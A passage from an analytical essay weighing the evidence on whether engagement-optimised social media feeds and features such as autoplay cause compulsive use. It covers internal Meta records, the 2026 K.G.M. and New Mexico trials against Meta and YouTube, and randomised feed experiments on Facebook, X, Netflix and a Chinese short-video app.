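
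Larooij and Törnberg overstate their result when they say these patterns arose without recommendation algorithms. Half of each character's timeline consisted of strangers' posts that had attracted many reposts, which is a simple form of engagement-based ranking. A version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order is more informative. In that version, the most popular character had 56 followers on average, down from 203, so ranking had caused much of the inequality. But the partisan groups were no less separate, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger.

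The language models in the simulation may have been reproducing descriptions of real social networks from their training data. Experiments that change real people's feeds are better evidence, and the simulation did not cover compulsive use. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that removing the ranking would remove every harm that occurs alongside it.

### Causes that act only on some people

The product may still have caused the harm even if nearly everyone harmed was already in trouble. Suppose an app has 100 lonely users and 100 others, and autoplay affects only the lonely ones. These invented figures show how many in each group would use the app compulsively.

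| Group | With autoplay | Without autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lonely users | 30 | 5 |
| 100 other users | 5 | 5 |

With autoplay on, 35 users are compulsive. Switching it off would prevent compulsive use in 25 of them, and so would ending their loneliness. Both causes are necessary for the same 25 cases, so it makes no sense to ask which explains most of the harm.

A researcher who surveyed this app's users would find that the lonely ones were six times as likely to use it compulsively. Autoplay wouldn't show up as a cause, because every user has it. Surveys of people who all use similar products also miss the effects of features those products share, so they tend to make personal circumstances look like the whole explanation.

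A small average effect can also conceal a large effect on a few people. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to use social media less, overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Everyone might have gained slightly, or a tenth of them might have gained ten times as much while the rest gained nothing. The average would be the same either way, so critics can't assume that a small average effect always conceals a badly harmed minority. In this experiment, though, people who scored higher on measures of addiction at the start did benefit more.

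To look for differences between individuals, Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, collected 44,211 daily diaries from 479 Dutch teenagers over 100 days, covering well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends. For about 60% of the teenagers, heavier social media use was associated with worse results on at least two of these measures and better results on none. About 14% had a mixture of better and worse results. Bernard (2026) points out in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health* that teenagers may scroll more because they already feel low, so the diaries don't establish that social media caused the worse results.

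More time on TikTok or YouTube generally went with worse results, while more time on WhatsApp or Snapchat tended to go with better results or no change. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest this is because teenagers use WhatsApp and Snapchat mainly to talk to friends, while TikTok and YouTube rely more on recommendations. A teenager's home life is the same whichever app they open, so it can't easily explain the difference, although a bad day might.

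## What company records and trials show about knowledge and intent

Diaries and surveys can't show what a company knew when it decided to keep a feature, which is the first point on which the four views disagree. A system that misjudges its users, or whose optimisation happens to find a harmful way to raise its score, can look the same from outside as one whose makers understood the harm and accepted it. Internal records can distinguish the two, especially records of what managers did when a safer option would have reduced engagement. Leaks and lawsuits have made many such records public since 2021, most of them from Meta.

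### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Facebook presented its switch to "meaningful social interactions" as a sacrifice. Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2018 that he expected the change to make people spend less time on the site but get more out of it. Later that month he told investors that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day. So the company does sometimes give up at least one kind of engagement.

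The new score also had a commercial motive. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2021, from leaked internal documents, that comments, likes and reshares had all fallen during 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The score addressed that fear by counting a substantial comment or a reshare as 30 likes, and an emoji reaction as five. These weights were based on a guess that people write long comments about what matters to them, which they do, but they also write them when they are furious.

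According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's data scientists found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage because it drew comments. The data scientists warned colleagues of unhealthy side effects on politics and news. Parties in Europe complained to the company that the new ranking rewarded them for negative posts.

Facebook accepted some fixes and resisted others. It stopped boosting posts likely to be reshared in long chains, but only for civic and health topics. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed a wider change. By her account, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but not to launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions", the company's engagement measure. Facebook did cut the general reshare weight that year. It also cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, after which people saw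 less misinformation and were just as active as before, as Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post* in October 2021.

Stepanov's note is the most telling of these records. A manager explained a harm and a remedy to the chief executive, who made the remedy conditional on its not reducing engagement much. The note is good evidence of knowledge, though it is one person's summary of a meeting. Some such condition is reasonable, since no company would accept a huge loss for a tiny benefit. That justification does not apply to the "angry" reaction, because Facebook could have made that change earlier without reducing activity.

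Nobody seems to have chosen the 2018 weights in order to make people angry. Misread behaviour or faulty proxies may largely explain how the trouble began, but they don't explain why it continued after the researchers had reported it. However, the episode concerned divisive and false posts, so it provides little evidence about whether Meta knew that people were struggling to stop using its apps.

### The case of K.G.M.

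A Los Angeles jury considered that subject in early 2026, in the first American lawsuit over social media addiction to reach a jury. The plaintiff, K.G.M., whose first name is Kaley, was 20. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, 10 or 11 (reports of the trial differ), and said that compulsive use as a child had worsened her mental health. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial without admitting wrongdoing.

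Kaley told the jury that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that she also said cyberbullying made her feel bad, but staying away from social media made her feel worse, so she kept scrolling. Her session logs would look the same if she had kept scrolling because she enjoyed it.

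According to a Meta document that the plaintiff's lawyers showed the jury, to "win big with teens" the company had to "bring them in as tweens". An 11-year-old was four times as likely to return to Instagram as to a rival app, according to another memo, even though Instagram's minimum age was 13. The lawyers also presented YouTube's "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016.

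These documents establish that Meta wanted young users and knew it had some below its own age limit, and that YouTube wanted more viewing. They are much weaker evidence about compulsive use, since children might return to an app four times as often simply because they like it better. Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, needed to show that senior officials at both companies were aware of harm to young people, and he told the jury that other internal documents proved this.

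Zuckerberg testified for a day. He said that Meta focuses on giving users value and does not design its platforms to maximise time spent, and he disputed the lawyers' reading of documents that suggested otherwise. He admitted that Meta struggles to enforce its age limit and said he wished it had made progress sooner. Two jurors later told reporters that his testimony "didn't sit well with us" and that he seemed to change parts of it.

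Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, rejected the word "addiction" but accepted that "problematic use" of Instagram was "real", describing it as spending too much time there, according to *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages* (Schulze and Leib, 2026). This amounts to admitting most of what critics mean by compulsive use. The admission leaves open when he learned of the problem, how common he believed it to be, and whether he thought Instagram's features were responsible.

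The defence attributed harm mainly to users' circumstances. Meta's lawyers pointed to Kaley's medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home and to her father's departure when she was 3. They also stressed that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube's lawyers argued that it is a video service more like television, and that Kaley had watched its short-form feed, YouTube Shorts, for only about a minute a day on average.

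That last figure helps YouTube less than it seems to, because the average leaves out the years in which Kaley says the habit formed. Shorts launched in 2020, when she was about 14. YouTube can fairly cite the figure against the claim that endless scrolling on its platform harmed her, since Shorts is the part of YouTube that scrolls endlessly, but not against complaints about autoplay or notifications.

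The evidence about Kaley's childhood was stronger, but it didn't settle what the jury had to decide. Her lawyers had to prove only that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*). Abuse at home and the design of an app can both be substantial factors.

### What the jury found

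On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found both companies liable. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's was 30%, or $1.8 million. Jurors voted ten to two on negligence, failure to warn and harm to Kaley, and nine to three on the amount of compensation and the split. A California civil verdict requires at least nine of twelve votes.

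The jury never decided whether the companies set out to addict children, although many people took the verdict as proof that they did, and Michigan Public reported that jurors had found the apps "deliberately built to be addictive". The jury's findings about Meta are in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), except for the finding on malice, which is in a separate *Verdict Form* covering damages and both companies. The jury answered yes to every question in this table.

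| What jurors had to decide about Meta | Lowest grade of fault that a "yes" requires |
|---|---|
| Was it negligent in the design or operation of Instagram? | Negligence |
| Did it know, or should it reasonably have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors? | Negligence |
| Did it fail to give a warning that a reasonable company would have given? | Negligence |
| Did it act with malice, oppression or fraud? | Knowledge |

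The second row is the easiest part of the verdict to over-interpret. Because the question included the words "or should it reasonably have known", a juror would answer yes whether they believed that Meta had studied the danger and carried on or that it had never looked but should have. The answer can't show which of these the jury believed.

Jurors had to find malice by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual civil one of more likely than not. California's Civil Code defines malice as either an intention to injure or despicable conduct carried on with wilful and conscious disregard for other people's rights or safety. Oppression also requires conscious disregard, and fraud requires deceit about something the defendant knew. A company can't consciously disregard a danger it has never noticed, so a yes on any of these grounds implies knowledge of some kind, though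 not necessarily an intention to injure.

Jurors did not have to specify the grounds for their finding on the verdict form. Lanier Law Firm's *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube* said that they had found "malice, oppression, and fraud", but the form joined the three with "or", so jurors did not need to find all of them.

YouTube's lawyers later challenged this finding. In court papers described in KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026), they argued that nothing in the evidence supported an inference that YouTube "actually believed" its service was harming young people. If they were right, YouTube might still have been negligent, but the punitive award against it would have no basis. The watch-time goal alone would not refute their argument.

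On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had harmed Kaley whatever content she saw, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from lawyers on Kaley's side, also quotes Kuhl's ruling. In the quoted passages, she found support for the view that Meta had operated Instagram with "willful and conscious disregard" for minors' safety, and cited evidence that YouTube had put profits ahead of their safety. Her language about Meta closely follows the part of the malice definition that requires knowledge. Much of it concerns whether the evidence could support the jury's conclusions, which is weaker than agreeing with them.

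Meta filed notice of appeal on 7 July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026) and YouTube on 13 July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). They are challenging the verdict partly on the grounds of free speech and legal immunity for what users post. If they win on those grounds, the verdict will be overturned, but the internal documents will be just as good evidence of what the companies knew.

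### New Mexico's case against Meta

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully misled people about the safety of its platforms and wilfully engaged in "unconscionable" practices. Fortune (2026) describes such practices as taking unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience. The jury counted 37,500 violations of each kind and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million.

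*Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability* (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyer told the jury that the state had to prove Meta "intentionally lied", and said that no witness or document did so. A company that wilfully hides a danger must have some idea that it exists, so deception is evidence of knowledge in a way that a design defect is not. But much of the trial concerned adults who used Instagram to find and exploit children, and the jury gave no separate total for compulsive use. The verdict is therefore better evidence that Meta concealed risks in general than that it concealed the risk of compulsive use.

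Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second phase without a jury. In August he ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the community at large. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). Meta has said it will appeal.

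Biedscheid's ruling, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), sets out the most detailed public evidence of what Meta knew about compulsive use. The main evidence comes from four different years.

- In 2018, an internal report classed autoplay, endless scroll, low-value notifications and updates to counts as "addictive-like", according to several witnesses.
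- In May 2020, a presentation on teenagers described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards" that brought them back to the app. A chart in it ran from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. The same presentation warned that teenagers' attraction to novelty and reward made them "very vulnerable" while the part of the brain that imposes limits was still developing.
- In August 2022, a presentation called "Late Night Use" reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users behaved in ways associated with problematic use. It put the share using the app at hours likely to displace sleep at 7.4%.
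- In June 2023, a research presentation reported that the youngest users felt the most interference with their lives, and that engagement had an especially strong influence on how Meta ranked posts for teenagers.

These documents strongly suggest that some people at Meta saw the problem. Staff had identified the features by 2018, explained why teenagers might be susceptible by 2020, and estimated how many showed signs of trouble by 2022. In 2023, the ranking of teenagers' feeds still relied on engagement. The notification chart also fits poorly with Zuckerberg's testimony that Meta doesn't design for time spent, although it shows only what notifications do, not that Meta decided to send more of them.

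None of this proves that the features caused the trouble. "Addictive-like" is a researcher's label for a kind of design. The 18.3% is the share of teenagers with certain behaviours, and some of them would have slept badly with any phone in the room. To learn how much of the problem came from autoplay, Meta would have had to switch it off for some users and later ask them whether they found it easier to stop. Few companies are better equipped to run that test. The charge of negligence looks strong if Meta never ran it after these warnings. If Meta did run it, the results would be more useful evidence than everything on the list.

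Biedscheid wrote in one heading that Meta "knowingly designed" its platforms to get as much engagement as possible, and that some of the ways it did so harm teenagers. "Knowingly" there applies only to designing for engagement, which few people dispute. The finding that Meta knew about the harm rests on the evidence under the heading, including testimony that Meta was aware addiction and problematic use were a concern. No one at Meta says in this evidence that they wanted teenagers to lose control of their use, so it supports a finding of knowledge much better than one of purpose.

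The American states' case against Meta also went to trial, but Meta settled for $17 billion while denying liability. A company may settle to avoid the risk of losing even when it expects to win, so the amount is evidence of what Meta thought a verdict might cost, and only indirect evidence of what it knew.

### How far the documents can be trusted

Meta has consistently complained that its opponents pick out damaging documents, and they do, because a lawyer's job is to present evidence that helps the client. A company with thousands of researchers and engineers will produce both alarming and reassuring slides every year, and plaintiffs won't show a jury the reassuring ones. A reader who sees only the alarming slides can't tell whether they reflected the company's settled view or one team's case for a bigger budget.

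A trial partly corrects for this selection, since the defence can produce the rest of the file. Meta's lawyers described its safety work at length in both cases, and Meta still lost. The presentation on late-night use is numbered among Meta's own exhibits in New Mexico, so Meta must also have thought it worth bringing to court. Perhaps it hoped that studying the problem would look responsible. Selection is a bigger worry with quotations from chat messages than with a percentage measured across Instagram's teenagers.

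The Los Angeles verdict is also limited because it concerns one person, so it provides no estimate of how many others have been harmed. Jurors decided that design was a substantial factor in Kaley's illness, and Meta's lawyers rightly reminded them that the case was not about society at large. Lawyers also choose whom to represent, so her case may not be typical. It is still evidence that this kind of harm can happen, and a jury that heard weeks of testimony about one person's life may judge that better than survey researchers could.

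Zachary Ward, an expert witness for New Mexico, testified that one in ten of the state's children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. He relied on published research and a 2023 survey of pupils, adjusted for the other influences the survey recorded. The adjustment can't rule out that unhappy teenagers turn to social media, and the figure covers every platform and feature, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Meta's design choices. The judge also cited usage figures for the most active 1% of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook, who spent at least 290 minutes a day there, but time spent doesn't show which of them were trying to stop.

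Biedscheid accepted that poverty, abuse and neglect also harm young people's mental health, and that Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X share the responsibility, but he did not think this excused Meta. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares his reasoning to a rule in injury law under which someone who strikes a person with an unusually thin skull is liable for the whole injury.

### When a known harm becomes a choice

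The documents matter most when nobody planned the harm. For example, a video app might turn on autoplay by default because a test showed that it increased viewing, without anyone considering the people who wanted to stop. At that stage, the harm is an unintended result of how the company chooses between test versions. A year later, its researchers report that many teenagers are staying up because the next video starts by itself. The managers work out that turning autoplay off by default would reduce viewing time by 2%, and they leave it on.

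The product is the same after that meeting, but the explanation for the harm has changed. The harm had continued because nobody had connected autoplay with lost sleep, and now it continues because the managers prefer the 2%. Their decision is now part of the reason a teenager is awake at two in the morning, and the fact that an automated test first selected the feature no longer excuses anyone. People who blame proxies can therefore be right about how the harm began, even though the company is to blame for its continuing.

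This argument requires that someone with the power to change the product knew about the harm and that a workable alternative existed. The evidence doesn't always meet these conditions. Stepanov's briefing of Zuckerberg meets the first, unlike a slide by a junior researcher. California law similarly allows punitive damages against a corporation only when an officer, director or managing agent was involved in the wrongdoing or approved it. On the second condition, Arvind Narayanan, testifying as an expert in New Mexico, listed several alternatives for Meta, such as asking users more often what they value and measuring results over longer periods than its usual short experiments.

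Keeping a harmful feature isn't always wrong. Carmakers know that their cars will kill people but keep selling them because the benefits are large and the remaining risk is expensive to remove. Meta can make a similar argument for recommendations, which help people find friends, news and customers, and Biedscheid agreed that its platforms are valuable to many New Mexicans. The defence is much weaker for a low-value notification sent to a 14-year-old at midnight, because hardly anyone would miss it.

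Meta employed people to study its effects on users, and their work is now evidence against the company. Much less such evidence has come out about other companies, which may have known less, written less down, or settled before a jury could see it.

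## What feed experiments show when one part is changed

Experiments are better suited to estimating how much of a harm would disappear if managers changed the product, which internal records can't show even when they prove that managers knew about the harm. Researchers can change the objective, the data or a design feature for a random group of users and keep everything else the same. The four views predict different results from these changes.

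| View | Stop ranking by engagement | Change the behaviour the system learns from | Remove a feature such as autoplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems mistake behaviour for preference | Harm falls if the new ranking reflects what people say they want | The feed follows the new behaviour, errors included | Harm falls somewhat, because fewer choices are automatic |
| Companies design for compulsive use | Harm falls little while the features remain | Little change | Unwanted use falls |
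| Optimising engagement is itself the cause | Harm falls | The system turns the new behaviour into more engagement | Harm falls, then returns as the system finds other ways to hold people |
| Users' circumstances explain most harm | Little change | Little change | Little change, because people find a substitute |

Several of these predictions overlap, so a single result rarely favours one view over the others. The experiments are also a weak test of the claim that companies pursue compulsive use for money, since they change the product for a few weeks but leave the company's incentives unchanged.

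### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter a few months before it became X. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users answered questions about all the tweets in shuffled order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

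The table shows how far the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. A difference of 0.47 means a typical tweet in the engagement-based feed was angrier than roughly 68% of tweets in the chronological feed.

| Users' judgement | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
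| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement-based feed also contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, and its political tweets left readers thinking worse of those opponents. Users slightly preferred its tweets overall, which counts against the idea that engagement-based ranking generally shows people what they don't want. But they valued the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen in date order, even though Twitter's own tests had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site.

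Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-based feed. By contrast, Agan and colleagues had found that on Facebook, the posts users said they wanted favoured their own racial or religious group less than the ranking did. People may still want partisan content after reflection, in which case a feed that shows them what they want can still be divisive. When Milli and colleagues chose the less hostile of equally wanted tweets, hostility fell sharply without the feed becoming more one-sided.

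Nobody used the third feed, so the audit can't show whether people would have spent less time on it or felt better. The ranking also chose about half of the tweets available to it, and a feed built from stated preferences might look quite different if it could draw on millions.

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one also changes more than the objective. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the same data for 376 of the users, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared in 94 users' chronological feeds and 179 users' ranked feeds. Right-leaning accounts also gained from the ranking, but the gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it, and its verification status. A system that optimises for engagement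 might be expected to favour agitating posts. Musk's reach is harder to interpret because it could reflect predicted engagement, a decision inside the company, or both.

### Switching the algorithm off

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* that the change substantially reduced users' time and activity on both platforms. Users saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Ranking by date therefore has its own effects on what people see, and some are worse than those of engagement-based ranking.

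The experiment found no significant effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The researchers measured it between two weeks and three months after the change. That result fits the view that users' circumstances matter more than the ranking, but there are two other explanations.

The experiment changed only some people's feeds, so it tested what happens when one person leaves the algorithm while their friends stay on it. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a chronological feed still contains posts that other users found through the algorithm and then reshared. If engagement-based ranking also encourages people to write angrier posts, a user who switches it off will still see those posts.

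The other is that the algorithm may already have had its effect. If years of ranked posts have influenced whom Maya follows and what she thinks, a few weeks of the newest posts from the same accounts may not undo that influence.

### Switching the algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test this second explanation because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

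| Effect of the switch | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 standard deviations | −0.06, possibly chance |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 standard deviations | No detectable change |
| Following any conservative account | 11.7%, against 8.0% of those who stayed chronological | No detectable change |
| Affective polarisation and party loyalty | No detectable change | No detectable change |
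| Well-being | No detectable change | No detectable change |

A likely reason for the missing effects in the last column is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Sample size does not explain them, because three times as many people had started on the algorithmic feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed users more conservative posts, more posts by political activists, and less than half as many posts from news organisations. People switched to it began following conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Switching back would therefore not have restored the feed they started with.

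Gauthier and colleagues did not switch the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people, so the lasting effect is an inference, though a well-supported one. Before the experiment, people who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, better educated and heavier users of X than those on the algorithmic feed. The results were much the same after adjusting for such differences, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, might still explain part of the gap between the groups.

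This is some of the best evidence that a real feed can change its users, but it is less clear whether it shows induced preference change. A new follow might only mean that someone discovered an account they would always have liked, as with the listener who discovers jazz. The changes in opinion, for example on the war in Ukraine, are harder to explain that way. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests that X's system changed people *because* doing so would bring in more engagement later. It scored each post on responses to that post, so the changes in opinion were probably a side effect.

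Turning off the algorithm doesn't always reduce engagement, either. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed increases engagement in about a third of months. It also finds that a chronological feed consistently makes the debate as a whole less segregated, an effect that surveys of individuals would miss. These are estimates of what would have happened under a chronological feed, so they are weaker evidence than trial results.

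### Reordering a ranked feed

Researchers can also leave a platform's algorithm running and rearrange the posts it delivers. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a browser extension intercepted posts in batches of 35 and reordered the political ones before they reached the user's screen. Moving hostile partisan posts down the feed for ten days narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

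*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap in feelings by 1.5 points, a small effect, though Stray and colleagues calculate that it would reverse about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Earlier experiments with Meta reduced reshares, demoted like-minded sources or removed political advertisements, and none had a detectable effect on polarisation. The new results suggest that changing the ranking can affect political feelings if it targets the right posts.

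When outsiders rearranged the posts, each user spent about 22 fewer seconds per day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The increase on X was surprising because a company that ranks posts to hold attention should lose some of it when outsiders change the order. X's ranking was therefore not getting as much time from users as it could have, and may have been optimising for other kinds of engagement, such as replies.

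People who saw the altered feeds were less polarised but reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of that decline in experience came from the two versions that added news or replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties. The altered feeds had no detectable effect on well-being. The extension that altered them worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so a platform that made the same changes for everyone might see larger effects, good or bad.

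### A sleep campaign that kept people up

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking system added a small bonus to the scores of these videos for a randomly chosen tenth of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos that the app serves a typical user each day.

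In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the eight-day campaign, the users eligible for the bonus spent 14.75% more time on the app at night and 2.18% more time overall. Their overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign ended, and their night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

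Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content. These people rarely had a chance to respond to it, so the system had little data for revising its estimate of their tastes. After the campaign gave them that chance, the feed shifted towards the kinds of video that fans of celebrity content also tend to watch. Time spent on live streams, which the campaign's ranking bonus did not affect, stayed the same.

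If this is right, the campaign created a small feedback loop. Someone who watched a favourite actor's whole message and then stayed up gave the system a positive example to train on, while someone who took the advice and put the phone down gave it no more data that night. The system got better at predicting which celebrities people liked, but gained no information about whether they wanted to sleep.

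The evidence that the recommender's learning caused the lasting increase is indirect, because the experiment varied who saw the reminders but not whether the system learned from the response. A cleaner test would show the reminders to two groups and keep one group's reactions out of the training data. The changes in the feed also don't quite fit the theory. After the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations was only 0.58% higher than in the control group, while the share for videos about games was 3.89% higher. Perhaps people who are awake late at night watch more videos about games, and the extra night-time use partly caused the change in the feed.

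The size of the effect is also a reason for some caution. Only 18.5% of the users eligible for the bonus received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. The averages therefore imply a very large increase in night-time use among people who received one because of the campaign. Luo and colleagues put it at 93%, which is probably too high because their baseline average includes people who never open the app at night. Even a much smaller increase would be remarkable for a single video of under thirty seconds.

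The researchers had no data on sleep or regret, so the harm is also an inference. But the platform ran the campaign to reduce late-night use and got more of it. The campaign would have looked like a success if judged only by how many people watched the reminders.

### Removing autoplay

The best evidence on a single feature comes from *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024). The study followed 76 regular Netflix users in the United States and randomly assigned half of them to turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. Netflix's records showed how much the participants watched during the study and in the six months before it.

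Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day and shortened the average session by 17.6 minutes, after allowing for changes in the group that kept it on. Before the study, participants had watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. Without autoplay, they took an average of 24 seconds longer to start the next episode. The time between sessions did not clearly change. This is roughly what Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts for a feature that makes it harder to stop without affecting the decision to start.

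With only 38 people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Both groups watched more during the study than before it, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix, but the group without autoplay increased its viewing by less.

It is unclear whether the lost minutes were unwanted. Before the experiment, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. These answers suggest that few were compulsive users. But 62% disagreed that they liked having videos play automatically, although all participants had autoplay on. At the end, participants were split on whether autoplay was worth having. The study excluded anyone who had ever turned autoplay off, so it may have missed the people autoplay bothered most.

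### Interrupting the scroll and silencing the phone

Most studies of infinite scroll interrupt the scrolling instead of removing the feature. In *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025), a reminder appeared after 15 minutes of unbroken scrolling, much like the ones TikTok and Instagram already offer, and people could dismiss it and carry on. *Can't Stop* describes a more irritating version that gradually covered the screen with 3,000 spots, nine-tenths of them in the last 30 seconds. Such studies can show whether a nuisance gets people to stop, but not how long they would have scrolled if the feed had ended. *Design Frictions on Social Media* cites an experiment that comes closer, in which people felt more in control when the content did not arrive all together in the usual infinite feed.

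Push notifications may not drive most phone checking. In a randomised trial with 205 people, turning them off for a week changed neither how often participants checked their phones nor their total screen time. It also had no effect on how much they felt they were overusing their phones or on their sense of control.

Habit may explain this, since a week is a short time to stop reaching for a phone. Allcott and colleagues achieved a lasting reduction with payments that ran for three weeks. The trial also stopped the alerts but not the messages, so people may have checked their phones to see what they were missing.

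*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* reports an experiment that changed when notifications arrived. It randomly assigned 237 people to receive them as usual, in batches at predictable times, or not at all. The paper concludes that batching can help. Making rewards predictable tests the slot-machine theory more directly than removing them does. But batching also reduces interruptions, which might explain the benefit instead.

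### What the pattern supports

Most of these experiments measured political outcomes. A few also asked about well-being, but the large ranking experiments provide almost no evidence about compulsive use. People spent less time on Facebook without the ranking algorithm, which could mean they escaped a habit they disliked or the feed had become duller. No large trial seems to have changed a feed for several months and counted how many people tried and failed to cut down.

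The best evidence for the view that systems mistake behaviour for preference comes from Twitter's political tweets, which held people's attention better than they matched what people wanted. The error was modest and did not extend to the feed as a whole. The sleep campaign complicates the usual remedy, which is to infer preferences more accurately. If Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender kept people up later because it had learned their tastes better. In that case, better inference helps only if it covers what people want to do with their evening as well as which videos they like.

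The autoplay experiment gives some support to the view that companies design for compulsive use, but the notification trial does not. Sinders and Gad el Rab could reply that the features work in combination, so removing one achieves little. That may be true, but if they give this reply whenever a single-feature trial finds no effect, testing their theory requires a trial that removes several features at once.

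Optimising engagement clearly affects people. Switching on X's algorithm made users more active and changed some of their opinions. The Chinese platform's recommender may have caused a campaign against late nights to increase them, though there is no sign that anyone at the platform wanted that outcome. But when outsiders used a browser extension to make X's feed less polarising, people spent slightly longer on it. This fits poorly with the stronger claim that the system has run out of harmless ways to raise engagement and has only harmful ones left.

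If users' circumstances explain most harm, changing the feed should have little effect on average well-being, and the experiments repeatedly failed to find one. But averages could conceal serious harm to a few people. The participants had also used the platforms for years, and nearly everyone they knew was still on the ordinary feed. The autoplay result is the hardest to explain by users' circumstances, since changing the setting presumably didn't change how lonely or bored they were. Participants may have spent the missing 21 minutes on YouTube instead, but the study recorded only Netflix viewing.

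## Where chatbot flattery and dependence come from

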